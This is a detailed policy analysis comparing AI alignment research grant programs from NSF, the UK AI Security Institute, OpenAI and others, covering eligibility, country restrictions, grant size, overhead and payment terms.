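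The cohort is weaker evidence than it appears. It is small, and the fund's interest in practical tests of frontier models favors organizations that specialize in them. The Frontier Model Forum's announcement also doesn't break down the proposals by type of host, so success rates can't be compared. Universities did better than other applicants if they sent 20 out of 100 proposals (one in five won, against about one in eleven for everyone else), but far worse if they sent 70.

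The reply mainly supports admitting companies, because NSF already accepted independent research nonprofits. The large AI developers employ many alignment researchers but can pay for the work themselves. Small firms need grants more, and the AI Safety Fund's cohort includes two clear examples, Faculty AI and Nemesys Insights. But neither of their projects is mainly about alignment. Faculty AI is testing biosecurity risks, and Nemesys is measuring how much AI helps people with tasks involving industrial control systems. On this evidence, NSF's ban on companies probably kept a few good applicants out of SLES but didn't exclude most of the expertise outside universities.

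## Choosing which individuals may lead a project

A university can qualify as a host even if many of the people who work or study there do not qualify as lead applicants, because the grant goes to the university, not the researcher. Under Colorado State University's *Incoming/Outgoing Key Person Procedures for Sponsored Awards* (2026), awards belong to institutions, so when a researcher leaves, the institution that holds the award decides whether to keep, transfer or end it. The host promises the funder that the work will get done, which is easier to ensure if the lead applicant is on its payroll.

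A fund can be open to independent researchers and still require a host organization. The Alignment Project will consider an independent researcher's idea but pays only organizations, so the researcher has to find one that will accept the grant. In contrast, OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants program offered grants directly to individuals in 2023.

### The employment rule

The AI Security Institute requires a lead applicant's employment contract with the host to last at least as long as the grant, regardless of seniority. A junior research assistant with two years left on her contract can lead a one-year project, but an emeritus professor with an office but no contract cannot.

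PhD students can lead a project only if their universities employ them, so their eligibility depends partly on the country where they study. Dutch and Scandinavian universities commonly hire doctoral candidates as staff, while British ones mostly do not.

The institute applies the rule to students fairly leniently. It still gives a proposal led by a PhD student a first review. If it shortlists the proposal, it asks an employed team member to take over as lead during the weeks set aside for improving proposals, and the student can stay on as a collaborator. But she needs an employed colleague who is willing to lead, which may be hard to find in a department where nobody else works on alignment.

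Collaborators don't need a contract with the host. They can even be individual consultants, whom the host pays and takes responsibility for. So the employment rule restricts who leads a project much more than who does the research. Leading still matters to newcomers, who could cite the grant as evidence of their record in their next application.

### Pairing independent researchers with a host

The AI Security Institute was already answering questions about affiliation and PhD students when the call opened on 30 July 2025. It held a webinar for applicants on 11 August and published further answers on 13 August. Asked about teams of one or two people, the institute said that independent researchers with a good idea could apply, but that it would decide case by case on pairing them with a host. It was more encouraging about people with no affiliation who wanted to leave company jobs for research,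 saying they were welcome to apply and would "usually be paired with a sponsoring organisation".

The invitation is consistent with the employment rule if the host hires the researcher for the length of the project. The grant can pay salaries, so it could fund the job. However, the institute described the host's role as receiving and managing the grant, which suggests that the researcher might remain independent, with no employment contract. The institute would then have to waive its rule for her. The institute did not say which arrangement it intended.

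If pairing doesn't involve employment, a PhD student with no contract would do better to apply as an independent researcher than to name her own university. The institute is very unlikely to have intended that, so an applicant would be safer assuming the host must employ her.

An independent researcher also can't complete the eligibility statement at the start of the application form until she has a host. The AI Security Institute expected such applicants, since its guidance lists "independent researcher" as an example of the status it would consider when putting together a funding package. But it didn't explain how they should complete the form, and it stopped taking questions on 13 August, the same day it published the webinar answers.

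Under the multi-agent safety call, independent researchers had to find a nonprofit themselves. This meant more work for them, but they knew it was their responsibility.

### Applicants without a research record

In its guidance, the AI Security Institute welcomes people who are "just beginning to explore" alignment and expects that solving it will require researchers who have never thought about it. When asked at the webinar whether career changers with little or no research experience could apply, the institute said it would judge each application individually, but that approval was less likely without relevant expertise and evidence of having delivered work "in the field".

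The institute probably used "the field" to mean the field in which the applicant proposes to work, since its selection criteria include whether the team has the expertise, experience and track record to carry out the project. If it meant alignment, a distinguished mathematician new to the subject would be at a disadvantage, contrary to the guidance.

A thin track record doesn't make an applicant ineligible, but it can prevent an application from being funded, because a proposal that fails on the team's ability to deliver cannot win. The application form helps less conventional applicants a little. It asks for the five most relevant outputs by the applicant and her collaborators, which can include patents, preprints and products as well as publications. An engineer could list software she has built, and someone with no outputs of her own could apply with a colleague who has several.

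### When the leader changes university

One applicant asked whether a researcher could take the grant with her to a new university. The institute answered that its agreement is with the original university and that it will terminate the agreement if she moves. It did not mention any way to transfer the grant or appoint a new leader.

NSF has four options when a principal investigator moves:

- The original host nominates a substitute to lead the project.
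- The award ends.
- The award moves to the new organization, if NSF and both organizations agree.
- The original host keeps the award and pays the new organization through a subaward, which passes on part of the grant.

The Alignment Project's rule is harsher, but fewer people are likely to encounter it because the grants are shorter. They typically last between four months and two years, while SLES projects could last up to four, long enough for many researchers to change jobs. A researcher already looking for a new post would still be wise to settle the move before applying. The institute allows a delayed start when necessary, including for new faculty who are still hiring, so she could apply through the new university and ask for a later date.

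### NSF's limits on investigators and unaffiliated people

NSF limited each person to one SLES proposal per deadline, whether as a project leader, senior team member or consultant. If five teams wanted the same expert in proving software correct as a consultant, she could work with only one of them. She might have been able to help the others as an unpaid collaborator, because that role isn't listed in the limit.

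NSF also capped each investigator at two awards over the life of the program. Because there were only two deadlines, the limit on proposals already kept ordinary applicants within this cap, so it would matter mainly for someone who joined a funded project later. NSF said it would enforce the limits strictly, keeping the earliest proposals and returning the rest without review. The limits prevented a few well-known professors from appearing on a large share of the roughly 18 planned awards, but also made scarce experts harder to recruit. The Alignment Project has no such limit. A researcher can submit several distinct proposals, but if more than one succeeds, she must show that she can run them at the same time.

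Under *Chapter I*, the part of NSF's current proposal guide that covers eligibility, unaffiliated individuals in the US and unaffiliated US citizens cannot receive direct funding from NSF. NSF excludes them because recipients must show that they can comply with federal rules on managing, spending and auditing grants. It strongly encourages individuals to join an organization that can. NSF does not count applicants for its postdoctoral fellowships as unaffiliated.

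The guide also discourages graduate students from submitting research proposals and advises them to work as research assistants to faculty members. Some NSF divisions accept proposals for dissertation grants, but a faculty member must submit them on the student's behalf. People whose employer makes them ineligible can sometimes apply through a second affiliation. NSF doesn't normally support scientists at other federal agencies, for example, but one who also has a faculty post can apply through the university.

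This edition of the guide covers proposals due from 20 May 2024, four months after the last SLES deadline. SLES applicants therefore followed earlier editions, but the program's own list of eligible applicants included only organizations, so individuals could not have applied anyway. NSF expects to replace the guide in early 2027. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) noted that many of the changes in the draft anticipated proposed revisions to the government-wide grant rules. The exclusion of unaffiliated individuals is based on those rules, so it could change too, although NSF has revised the draft since that article appeared.

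### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI launched its program with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to support research on aligning AI systems more capable than humans. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, the program offered $10 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. OpenAI didn't say how much came from Schmidt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* said at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organizations.

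Applicants didn't need any experience in alignment, and OpenAI was looking for people new to the subject. It promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. Grantees had to send a short email every quarter and make their results public at the end. This is far less paperwork than the Alignment Project's monthly claims and milestone reports.

Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. OpenAI generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to the students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. Students who needed more could apply for an ordinary grant. A PhD student could therefore lead a project, which the Alignment Project rarely allows.

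OpenAI could do this partly because neither federal grant rules nor the tax law on foundation grants applied to its own money. Even so, researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) had to apply through the university, which managed and submitted their applications and set an internal deadline of 9 February 2024, nine days before OpenAI's, according to UTS's *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*.

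The student fellowship seems to have run only once. OpenAI had hoped to continue it if the first year went well, but dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, about three months after applications closed. In April 2026 it announced a different program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which funds outside researchers from September 2026 to February 2027 (The Next Web, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, 2026). OpenAI also gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, whose employment rule would have excluded many of the students OpenAI had once wanted to pay directly.

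### Four people who want to lead a project

Suppose four people each wanted to lead a twelve-month project in the first round of the Alignment Project, and each had a good idea within the program's scope.

A tenured professor meets both requirements because she has a host and a contract with no end date. But the institute will terminate the agreement if she takes a job elsewhere after the award. If she expects to move, she should apply through the new university and ask to start once she is there. In SLES, she could have been ruled out before the award just for agreeing to be a consultant on a colleague's proposal.

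A postdoc with eight months left on her contract has a host but fails the employment rule. Shortening the project doesn't help much. If she applied on the deadline of 10 September 2025, her contract would end around 10 May 2026. The institute planned to announce decisions by 19 November, then allowed two weeks to sign the agreement and about two more to begin, so she could start in mid-December with less than five months left. That is long enough for the shortest projects the institute funds directly, but short of the six months or more it generally recommends. The awards became public only in February 2026. If she had heard then, she would have had about three months left.

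Her best option is an extension to her contract, which the grant could help pay for. But she needs the contract to get the grant, and her university may want the grant before it offers the contract. A written promise to extend her contract if she wins might satisfy both the university and the institute, but the institute's answers don't cover this case, so she should ask it before applying. Otherwise, a permanent colleague could lead, with her as a named collaborator. At NSF, the university submits the proposal, so she would first have to persuade it to name her as principal investigator.

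A PhD student without an employment contract also fails the employment rule, though the institute may not apply it until after shortlisting her proposal. The simplest solution is for her supervisor to lead. She should arrange this before applying, because a supervisor who first hears of the project after shortlisting has only a few weeks to read it and decide whether to take responsibility for it. NSF would also direct her to her supervisor, while Fast Grants would have suited her best.

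An engineer leaving a company has no host, which is a problem from the start of the application. The institute might pair her with an organization, but she can't count on it. She would do better to ask a university or nonprofit herself to employ her for twelve months if the grant comes through. This would satisfy the employment rule and let her keep her current job until the decision. A similar arrangement with a US university or research nonprofit would have made her eligible for SLES.

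She also has to convince reviewers that she can do research. Patents, products and an experienced collaborator would all help. If no host will hire her, she could still build a record by working as a consultant on someone else's project. The AI Security Institute expects its next grant programs to be "academic", so she should find out whether they will accept people from outside universities before she resigns.

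## Choosing which countries are covered

People often describe a grant program as national or international, but a funder makes four separate decisions about geography:

- *Nationality*: which citizens may lead or join a project.
- *Registration*: where the host organization must have its legal home.
- *Place of work*: where the researchers may carry out the project.
- *Destination of the money*: which countries the grant may reach, including through subawards and consultants.

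Suppose a Kenyan cognitive scientist employed by the University of Toronto wants to spend the project year in Berlin and pay a team in Nairobi to run her experiments. Her application involves three countries, and Kenya is both her country of nationality and a destination for the money. A funder might accept applicants of any nationality but reject her employer, or accept her employer but refuse to pay the Nairobi team.

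### SLES and its US hosts

NSF decided who could lead SLES projects based on their employer, regardless of citizenship. An American citizen on the faculty of the University of Toronto was therefore ineligible, even though a Kenyan citizen on the faculty of Ohio State could lead a project. AI Forge is stricter because it restricts both the host and the leader's immigration status.

If any of the money would go to an eligible American university's campus abroad, NSF wanted the applicants to explain how this would benefit the project and why they couldn't do the work in the United States. Carnegie Mellon, for example, has a campus in Rwanda. A professor in Pittsburgh who wanted to pay a colleague there would have needed to justify it, even if she hired the colleague as a consultant. She could probably have justified it for a study of how Rwandans interpret an AI system's behavior, but probably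 not for a mathematical proof.

### Foreign partners under NSF's guide

NSF says in its current proposal guide that it rarely funds foreign organizations directly, but it will consider joint projects if the applicants request money only for the American part. A team in Toronto can therefore work on an NSF project unpaid or with Canadian money, and NSF doesn't ask the applicants to justify the expense, since it isn't paying for it.

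Sending NSF money abroad is harder. If the applicants consider a foreign partner essential and want to pay it through a subaward or as a consultant, they must explain at least four things:

- why the partner can't get the money in its own country
- why it can do the work more effectively than an American could
- what it offers that US researchers generally lack, such as rare expertise, data or access to a place
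- what opportunities for education, training or research it gives the United States.

Applicants put these answers in the project description and tick a box on the cover sheet. NSF's *Chapter II* warns that the agency may return a proposal without review if the proposal doesn't follow the guide's instructions.

SLES applicants followed earlier editions but probably faced a similar test, worded less precisely. In its summary of the changes, NSF (2024) described the section on foreign organizations as clarifying what information applicants had to provide.

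The four questions favor some kinds of alignment research over others. An experiment on how Kenyans read an AI system's intentions needs Kenyan participants, so a team in Nairobi can give a good answer to the question about access. A theorist in Toronto has a weaker case, because someone in Ohio might be able to prove the same theorem. She would also struggle to show that she can't get Canadian money, since CIFAR now funds alignment research. She would be more likely to join the project unpaid, however good she was.

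### New research security rules

These rules mostly concern where the money goes, but NSF has since added others about whom its researchers work with and what foreign ties they have. Under the 2024 guide, current members of a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" can't hold a senior role on a proposal, or on any award made after 20 May 2024. US law uses that term for certain foreign schemes that recruit researchers on improper terms, such as a duty to hide the arrangement from their employer. NSF aimed to decide in six months, so some awards from the January 2024 SLES deadline may have been made late enough for this rule to apply.

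NSF's *Important Notice* of July 2025 added a requirement that hosts keep copies of the contracts for their senior researchers' foreign jobs and funding, and show them to NSF on request. Since 2 December 2025, those researchers have also had to certify that they have taken research security training.

A few days later, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) barred funding for any university that has an agreement with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-backed center for language and culture, unless NSF's director grants a waiver. An American alignment researcher could therefore lose access to NSF funding even if she has no connection to the institute. The document also updated the rules for universities' annual reporting of foreign support of $50,000 or more from sources linked to a "country of concern". These changes apply to awards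 made from 8 December 2025, which is too late to affect SLES, but they would apply to any successor.

#### The planned ban on restricted entities

NSF announced the largest change, which is still to come, in a letter of 8 July 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The agency would stop funding research with organizations on US government restricted lists, or with their employees. During an NSF award, senior researchers could not hold a post at a listed organization or accept research support from one, and they and their universities would have to certify this when they apply. The ban would also cover unpaid collaborators, so foreign scientists could no longer avoid restrictions by working without pay.

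Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that NSF previously weighed such cases one by one. The agency now says that precautions on individual projects are not enough.

The ban would affect Chinese institutions most, though the letter doesn't single out China. A *Science* article, excerpted in DC Sociological Society's *New NSF policy would ban almost all collaborations with Chinese scientists* (2026), describes the ban as covering nearly all of the country's research institutions. That may be an overstatement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *多所中国高校被封杀* (2026), identified Beihang, Sichuan and Sun Yat-sen universities among those on US lists, but did not find that Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang, which are some of China's best, were listed as whole universities. A laboratory inside one of them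 could still be listed separately.

Researchers also don't know exactly what NSF will count as collaboration. They want NSF to say whether it includes an open conversation at a conference or a shared byline on a paper whose authors worked independently, according to *损人不利己！美国NSF推新规* (2026), the Chinese-language site 华侨网's summary of the *Science* article.

NSF tied the ban to the guide that will replace the current one. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* told researchers to expect it on 1 October 2026, but NSF now expects the new guide in early 2027. Applicants have reason to prepare before then. The University of Kentucky's *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* already asks researchers to have any foreign partners on NSF projects checked against the lists. The University of South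 Alabama's *Research Security* warns that NSF has begun to incorporate the restrictions ahead of the full policy.

#### A wider ban by country

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for all federal grants, has proposed going further by barring collaboration with whole countries of concern, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *OMB Moves The Wolf Amendment Government-Wide* (Klein, 2026) compares the proposal to the restriction on NASA's dealings with China that Congress has renewed since 2011.

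The two bans differ in how they affect work with Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recently hired from Berkeley. As 华侨网 explains, an NSF grantee could still work with him under NSF's ban, since Tsinghua isn't on the lists, but not under OMB's. Both bans depend on his employer, not his nationality, and OMB's also depends on the employer's country.

A stopgap spending law signed on 2 September 2026 blocks OMB from finishing its rule until 11 December, as Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) explains. McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal in December. The law's effect on NSF's narrower ban is less clear. NSF based its draft guide partly on OMB's proposed changes, but the ban on restricted entities is NSF's own policy.

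### The Alignment Project and its checks

The AI Security Institute set no limit on nationality and had open rules on hosts and places of work, so the Kenyan scientist in Toronto could propose her whole plan, including the year in Berlin and the payments to Nairobi.

NSF requires applicants to justify a foreign payment before it makes the award. The AI Security Institute leaves that judgment to the host, which is responsible for its collaborators. A cautious university might ask many of the same questions as NSF.

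Some applicants could still fail for reasons connected with their country. The institute wanted each host's legal registration number from its national regulator, so an informal research group in Nairobi would have needed a registered organization to apply on its behalf. The institute also encouraged hosts to give a DUNS number, a commercial identifier for organizations, to speed up the checks. Researchers who planned to share data across borders had to agree with the institute on how to do so while improving their proposals.

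The institute names no excluded country in its answers to applicants. But separately from its money-laundering checks, UK sanctions law would presumably stop it from paying a host under financial sanctions. An American partner would also have to obey US sanctions, so some coalition members might be unable to fund a host that passes the British checks.

NSF requires the organization that applies to have a Unique Entity Identifier and an entry in the System for Award Management, the federal government's database of grant recipients and contractors. Most American universities already have both, but a small nonprofit applying for the first time may not, and should register before it starts work on a proposal.

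### Two calls from 2026

Two more recent calls use geography differently. Astralis Foundation and its collaborator, Macroscopic Ventures, offered around $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make advanced AI safe. Most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million, and applications closed on 23 October 2026. The foundation had no fixed list of countries, but it had in mind Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and several others, plus the EU.

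Those countries are the subject of the research, which is separate from where applicants live or work. Kenya isn't among the examples, so someone who wanted to write about Kenyan policy would first have to persuade the foundation that Kenya was relevant.

The call is mainly about policy, such as how these countries could use their place in the chip supply chain to gain influence, or how they could help the great powers coordinate. It describes misaligned AI as one of the dangers, but a researcher working on new ways to train honest systems would have little to propose. The part closest to alignment research is the idea that middle powers could evaluate AI systems as independent third parties.

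Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Individuals, teams, nonprofits and companies could apply by 31 October 2026, typically for $30,000 to $100,000. In exceptional cases, the institute considers applicants who want only money. The Kenyan scientist's year in Berlin doesn't matter to the Alignment Project, but it would be one of her main advantages here. A colleague who stayed in Nairobi would have a much weaker application, though she could offer to work at a hub for short, intensive periods if she could get a visa.

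The priority for in-person work is a selection criterion and doesn't formally exclude anyone, but it may have nearly the same effect as exclusion for people who can't travel.

The nodes don't appear to be co-funded, since Foresight names no other funder. Applicants can let Foresight share their proposals with Lightcone Commons, which may consider giving them additional money, but the two organizations don't run a joint program. The nodes also cover subjects outside alignment, including nanotechnology and whole-brain emulation, alongside "decentralized alignment" and ways to assess AI risk.

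### Arguments for national limits

One argument for limiting which countries are covered is that governments have to account for public money, which is harder when it goes abroad. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, stopped making awards with foreign subawards in 2025. NIH said it had to be able to report every dollar spent on foreign collaborations, which its existing system didn't allow. But NIH called the halt a temporary pause while it set up a new kind of award that it could track, which undercuts the argument for a permanent limit. A funder with the same worry could improve its records, or pay foreign hosts in arrears as the AI Security Institute does.

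Governments also want to build expertise at home. NSF's question about training and research opportunities for the US and CIFAR's decision to reserve its money for Canadian research both reflect this aim. This is reasonable, since a government that wants to regulate AI will need people nearby who understand it. But when every government does the same, a scientist in Nairobi depends on Kenya having an alignment fund, and NSF's first question for foreign partners is why they can't get money at home. The Alignment Project partly avoided this problem by letting one partner reserve money while others funded people elsewhere.

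The security argument has the most political support in Washington. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) in May. The Senate version would ban using federal research awards to collaborate with any organization on a US restricted list. Moolenaar praised NSF's ban as common sense and urged other agencies to copy it.

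The best-known reply came from Rebecca Keiser, now NSF's chief of staff. Two years before the ban, when she was NSF's head of research security, she said the US could not keep its lead in science if it was "fixated on achieving zero risk" (Society of Environmental Journalists, *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, 2026). Peter Michelson, a physicist at Stanford, thinks the new policy will only harm American science. Harvard similarly argues that OMB's overhaul as a whole would damage the nation's security and competitiveness (Sweet, *University opposes changes to federal-grant guidelines*, 2026). The biology federation FASEB supports stronger research security but thinks parts of NSF's draft guide could work against it (Neely, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*, 2026).

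The Chinese government's side has an interest in the outcome, but one of its arguments deserves attention. In *NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, published in the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Hu (胡, 2026) points out that the lists serve other purposes. The Commerce Department's list, for instance, controls exports, and export rules don't cover published basic research. Hu also cites a report by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, which found that joint US–Chinese papers fell 20% between 2017 and 2024 and that the drop didn't slow China's scientific rise. The English version, *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), predicts that American researchers will also avoid Chinese partners who aren't on any list.

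In alignment research, the effect of a ban depends largely on what the researchers plan to publish. NSF now requires grantees to share the data behind a paper when it comes out, with some exceptions. A listed Chinese laboratory could read a newly published method for detecting deceptive AI the same day as everyone else. The ban would mainly keep it away from unfinished work and the people doing it. That could matter a great deal for a project that looks for ways to break an AI system's safeguards, but much less for one that proves theorems. Bans by institution and by country apply equally to both projects.

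### Arguments for open entry

One argument for open programs is that alignment researchers are scarce, and one country is unlikely to have all the best ones. A US-only program can still fund foreign researchers who move to the US. SLES had no nationality rule, so a Kenyan scientist could lead a project once an American university hired her. But few people can change jobs and countries for a grant of three or four years, especially if they aren't yet sure they want to work on alignment.

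An open call also doesn't guarantee that grants will reach many countries. Researchers from 42 countries applied to the Alignment Project, and eight countries received funding.

Open programs may also bring more varied ideas to the field. In its government grant listing, the AI Security Institute says it wants to expand the "scale and diversity" of approaches. But an applicant's country may be a poor guide to whether they will add new ideas. Machine-learning researchers in Boston and Toronto read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and either might learn more from a psychologist at their own university than from each other. The case for open programs is stronger when location changes the evidence. People who speak different languages or have less experience with AI may misread a system in different ways, and a program that funds experiments only in Ohio would miss this.

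Finally, if a badly aligned system could harm people everywhere, a government should want the best research wherever it happens, even if it has to pay for some of it. When the Alignment Project began, Greenberg, a writer for the technology site DIGIT, quoted a supporter who called international coordination "necessary".

Critics could object that each government would rather let others pay for research that protects everyone. British taxpayers might ask why they should fund a laboratory in Toronto when Canada benefits just as much. Canada contributed its own money to the Alignment Project, which at least partly answers them. Kenya and most other countries whose researchers could apply did not contribute, so the fund still relies on a few governments and private donors being willing to pay for work abroad.

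## Setting grant size, duration and payment terms

SLES offered Foundation grants of up to $800,000 and Synergy grants of up to $1.5 million. NSF planned up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each deadline. If every winner had received the maximum, the total would have been $10 million, the program's annual budget, so NSF seems to have expected most applicants to request close to the maximum.

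Alignment Project grants usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, but the AI Security Institute told applicants that a larger request would not hurt their chances if they could justify it. In the first round, more than 60 projects shared £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 each. NSF planned 18 SLES awards, which would average about $1.1 million (£830,000) each.

SLES grants were larger on average, but they had to last longer. The table shows the most a project could receive per year, using the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's pledge to the Alignment Project.

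| Tier | Largest usual grant | Length | Most money per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES Foundation | $800,000 | Up to 3 years | About $267,000 (£200,000) over the full 3 years |
| SLES Synergy | $1.5 million | Up to 4 years | $375,000 (£280,000) over the full 4 years |
| Alignment Project, general advice | £1 million | 6 to 24 months | £500,000 over 24 months; £1 million if the project lasts a year or less |
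| Alignment Project, paid directly by the institute | £1 million | 4 to 6 months | £1 million |

Few teams could spend money at the highest of these rates. Spending £1 million in six months means spending about £167,000 a month, which is hard without a large existing staff or very high computing costs.

### Conflicting advice on project length

The Alignment Project's documents are inconsistent about how long a project should be. The AI Security Institute told applicants both of the fund's ranges shown in the table and said the shorter one was not a strict limit. But its cost guidance assumes every project will last four to six months. When someone at the webinar asked about the "4-18 month project duration", the institute answered the question without correcting the figure.

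The general advice is probably the best guide, since CIFAR's awards from the same round run for a year. But applicants who didn't know which funder would pay for their project couldn't tell which range applied. Someone who read only the cost guidance might have cut a good twelve-month project in half, or not applied.

The advice on start dates also changed. An earlier version of the application guidance set the first project meeting within two weeks of signing the agreement. The later version added "ideally" to the timetable but kept the firmer wording in another passage. The institute eventually explained that it preferred a quick start but would try to accommodate a date as late as March 2026 if the applicant requested it in the application.

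### How much overhead leaves for research

Overhead means shared costs such as rent and administration. NSF set no special limit on overhead in SLES, so universities could charge their normal rates. But the limits on grant size applied to the total budget, including overhead.

If a university charges overhead at 55% of direct costs (the costs of the research itself), each dollar of research uses $1.55 of the grant. An $800,000 grant therefore pays for about $516,000 of research and $284,000 of overhead. At an American university, the researcher would usually have somewhat more than $516,000, because these universities usually charge no overhead on some direct costs, such as equipment and tuition.

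A colleague at a university that charges 30% would have about $615,000 for research from the same grant. The first university could not make up the difference by offering its own money in the proposal, because NSF prohibited voluntary cost sharing. The ban also kept rich universities from improving their chances by offering to fund part of the project.

According to the AI Security Institute, hosts in the Alignment Project could claim no overhead, overhead equal to 20% of their labor costs, or a figure they calculated themselves. The 20% option was the quickest because it needed no further documents. A host that calculated its own figure had to wait for the institute to review it.

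If salaries make up 80% of direct costs, overhead at 20% of labor comes to 16% of direct costs. An $800,000 grant would leave about $690,000 for research. The researcher is better off, but a university whose real overhead is 55% would have to cover the difference from other income. It would probably prefer to calculate its own figure and accept the delay.

Other funders in the coalition have different rules for their own grants. ARIA's *Eligible expenditure guidance*, for example, allows 25% of labor costs plus 5% of all other costs without further justification.

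The Alignment Project paid overhead only for the host institution. If a university in Boston led a project with a team at a university in Nairobi, only the Boston university could claim for its administration. A partner with little money of its own might hesitate to join.

### Paying for people

#### A PhD place

A SLES grant could support a doctoral student for most of a degree. A professor with $516,000 for research over three years has $172,000 a year. If a student costs $60,000 a year and a postdoc $90,000, she can employ one of each and have $22,000 a year left for travel and computing.

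The Alignment Project didn't fund whole PhDs. A professor could use a twelve-month grant from it to pay a current student who wanted to spend a year on alignment. If she recruited a new student, she would need another source of money for the remaining years, which is a serious risk in a field where her department has no other funding.

#### A postdoc

Postdocs can do more in a year than new students, but a professor has to recruit them first. If recruitment takes four months, she can offer an eight-month job on a twelve-month project, or a two-month job on a six-month project. Many good candidates won't move to another city for even eight months of work.

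When applicants raised this problem at the webinar, the AI Security Institute answered that they could build recruitment into the timeline and that it would not reject a strong proposal just because the team still had to hire. A professor who needs a postdoc would do best to ask for a later start, so that recruiting doesn't use up project time.

These answers help, but short grants still favor groups that already employ the right people, because they can begin at once. Many of those groups are likely to be in machine learning. A linguist who wants to hire her first programmer has to recruit one before she can start.

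#### A professor's time

The institute had no preference between funding postdocs and funding the lead researcher's own time. A few months free of teaching may be the most useful thing a short grant can buy a professor from another field, because she can try an alignment problem without committing herself or a student to the subject for years.

The grant wouldn't pay for a psychologist to take a course in machine learning, because the institute excluded training. She could add a paid collaborator who already had the skills, and learn from him as they worked. The rule mainly disadvantages psychologists who don't know such a person, since they may be unable to put together a credible team.

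Her experiments might also need ethics approval if they involve people, which proving a theorem doesn't require. The institute said it would decide case by case whether funding could start before approval. A two-month wait for an ethics committee would take up a third of a six-month grant.

#### A small nonprofit

When a grant ends, a small nonprofit may have no other income to pay its staff. Suppose it wins £240,000 for 12 months, salaries make up four-fifths of its direct costs, and it claims overhead at 20% of salaries. It gets about £166,000 for salaries, £41,000 for other research costs and £33,000 for overhead.

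The overhead has to cover rent, accounts and legal advice, among other things. The AI Security Institute would not pay to set up a new organization, including registration, a bank account and a website. It also excluded contingency costs, so the nonprofit could not set aside part of the grant for cost overruns.

That exclusion makes the exchange-rate risk worse for foreign hosts. They had to convert their budgets into pounds at the rate on the day they applied. A host that applied in September 2025 and started a one-year project in March 2026 would still be receiving payments at that rate about 18 months after applying. If the pound fell by 10% against the host's currency, the host would be £24,000 short on a £240,000 budget, with no reserve to cover the gap.

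### Equipment and computing

Short projects make it expensive to buy equipment. Hosts in the Alignment Project had to subtract from their claim whatever an item would still be worth when the project ended. If a lab bought a £30,000 server for a six-month project and could then sell it for £20,000, it could claim only £10,000. The institute also wanted the project to account for more than half of the equipment's use.

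Renting computing power avoids this problem. The AI Security Institute said applicants could request some of the fund's cloud credits, or dedicated hardware if their work needed it for security reasons. The SLES call included no comparable offer, so a team would presumably have paid for computing from its budget.

Credits matter most to people outside the large AI companies and the best-equipped universities. A mathematician who rarely runs experiments could use them to test an idea on a real model without building a cluster. However, applicants had to estimate their budgets before the institute explained how it would allocate the credits, which would be harder for newcomers.

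### Paying first and claiming later

Because the Alignment Project paid in arrears, a host that spends a £240,000 grant evenly over 12 months first has to pay out £20,000 a month itself. Suppose it files its claim at the end of each month and the money arrives 30 days later:

1. At the end of the first month, the host has spent £20,000 and files its first claim.
2. At the end of the second month, it has spent £40,000 and received nothing.
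3. The first £20,000 then arrives, which reduces the gap to £20,000.
4. By the end of the third month, the gap is back to £40,000, and the cycle repeats.

The host therefore needs about £40,000 of its own, which is more than the £33,000 the small nonprofit would receive for overhead in the whole year. If it has to borrow, it would probably have to pay the interest out of the overhead money, because the institute doesn't list interest as a direct cost.

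The gap grows if more of the spending comes early. If the host spends £60,000 on software licenses and data in the first month and the remaining £180,000 evenly over the year, it will have paid out £90,000 by the end of the second month. A late progress report would also widen the gap. In the example with even spending, a one-month delay would raise it to £60,000.

An advance of £40,000 would solve the small nonprofit's problem if the institute agreed to make one of its exceptional advance payments and didn't recover it too early in the project. Computing credits also help, because the host doesn't have to buy that computing time and wait to be reimbursed.

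### Whether the terms change the research

Funders often hope that larger or longer grants will make researchers bolder. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) tested this by surveying professors at about 150 of the largest US research universities. They emailed 131,672 people and analyzed answers from 4,175.

Each professor imagined receiving an unexpected grant. The researchers randomly set its size between $100,000 and $2 million and its length between two and ten years. The professor then chose the two most important changes the grant would make possible from a list of five: taking more risks, working faster, moving into less familiar subjects, enlarging current projects, and making results more reliable. Since nobody had applied for the grant, the answers could show how its terms affect professors' plans, separately from what kind of professor it attracts.

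The effects were small. By the study's estimates, doubling the length of a grant lowers the share of professors who choose to work faster by about four percentage points, from an average of 36%. Length had no clear effect on risk-taking overall, but it made tenured professors more willing to take risks. Professors with larger grants were more likely to enlarge their current projects and seemed slightly less likely to try new subjects. More realistic changes in size or length, of 15% to 30%, moved the shares by only one or two percentage points.

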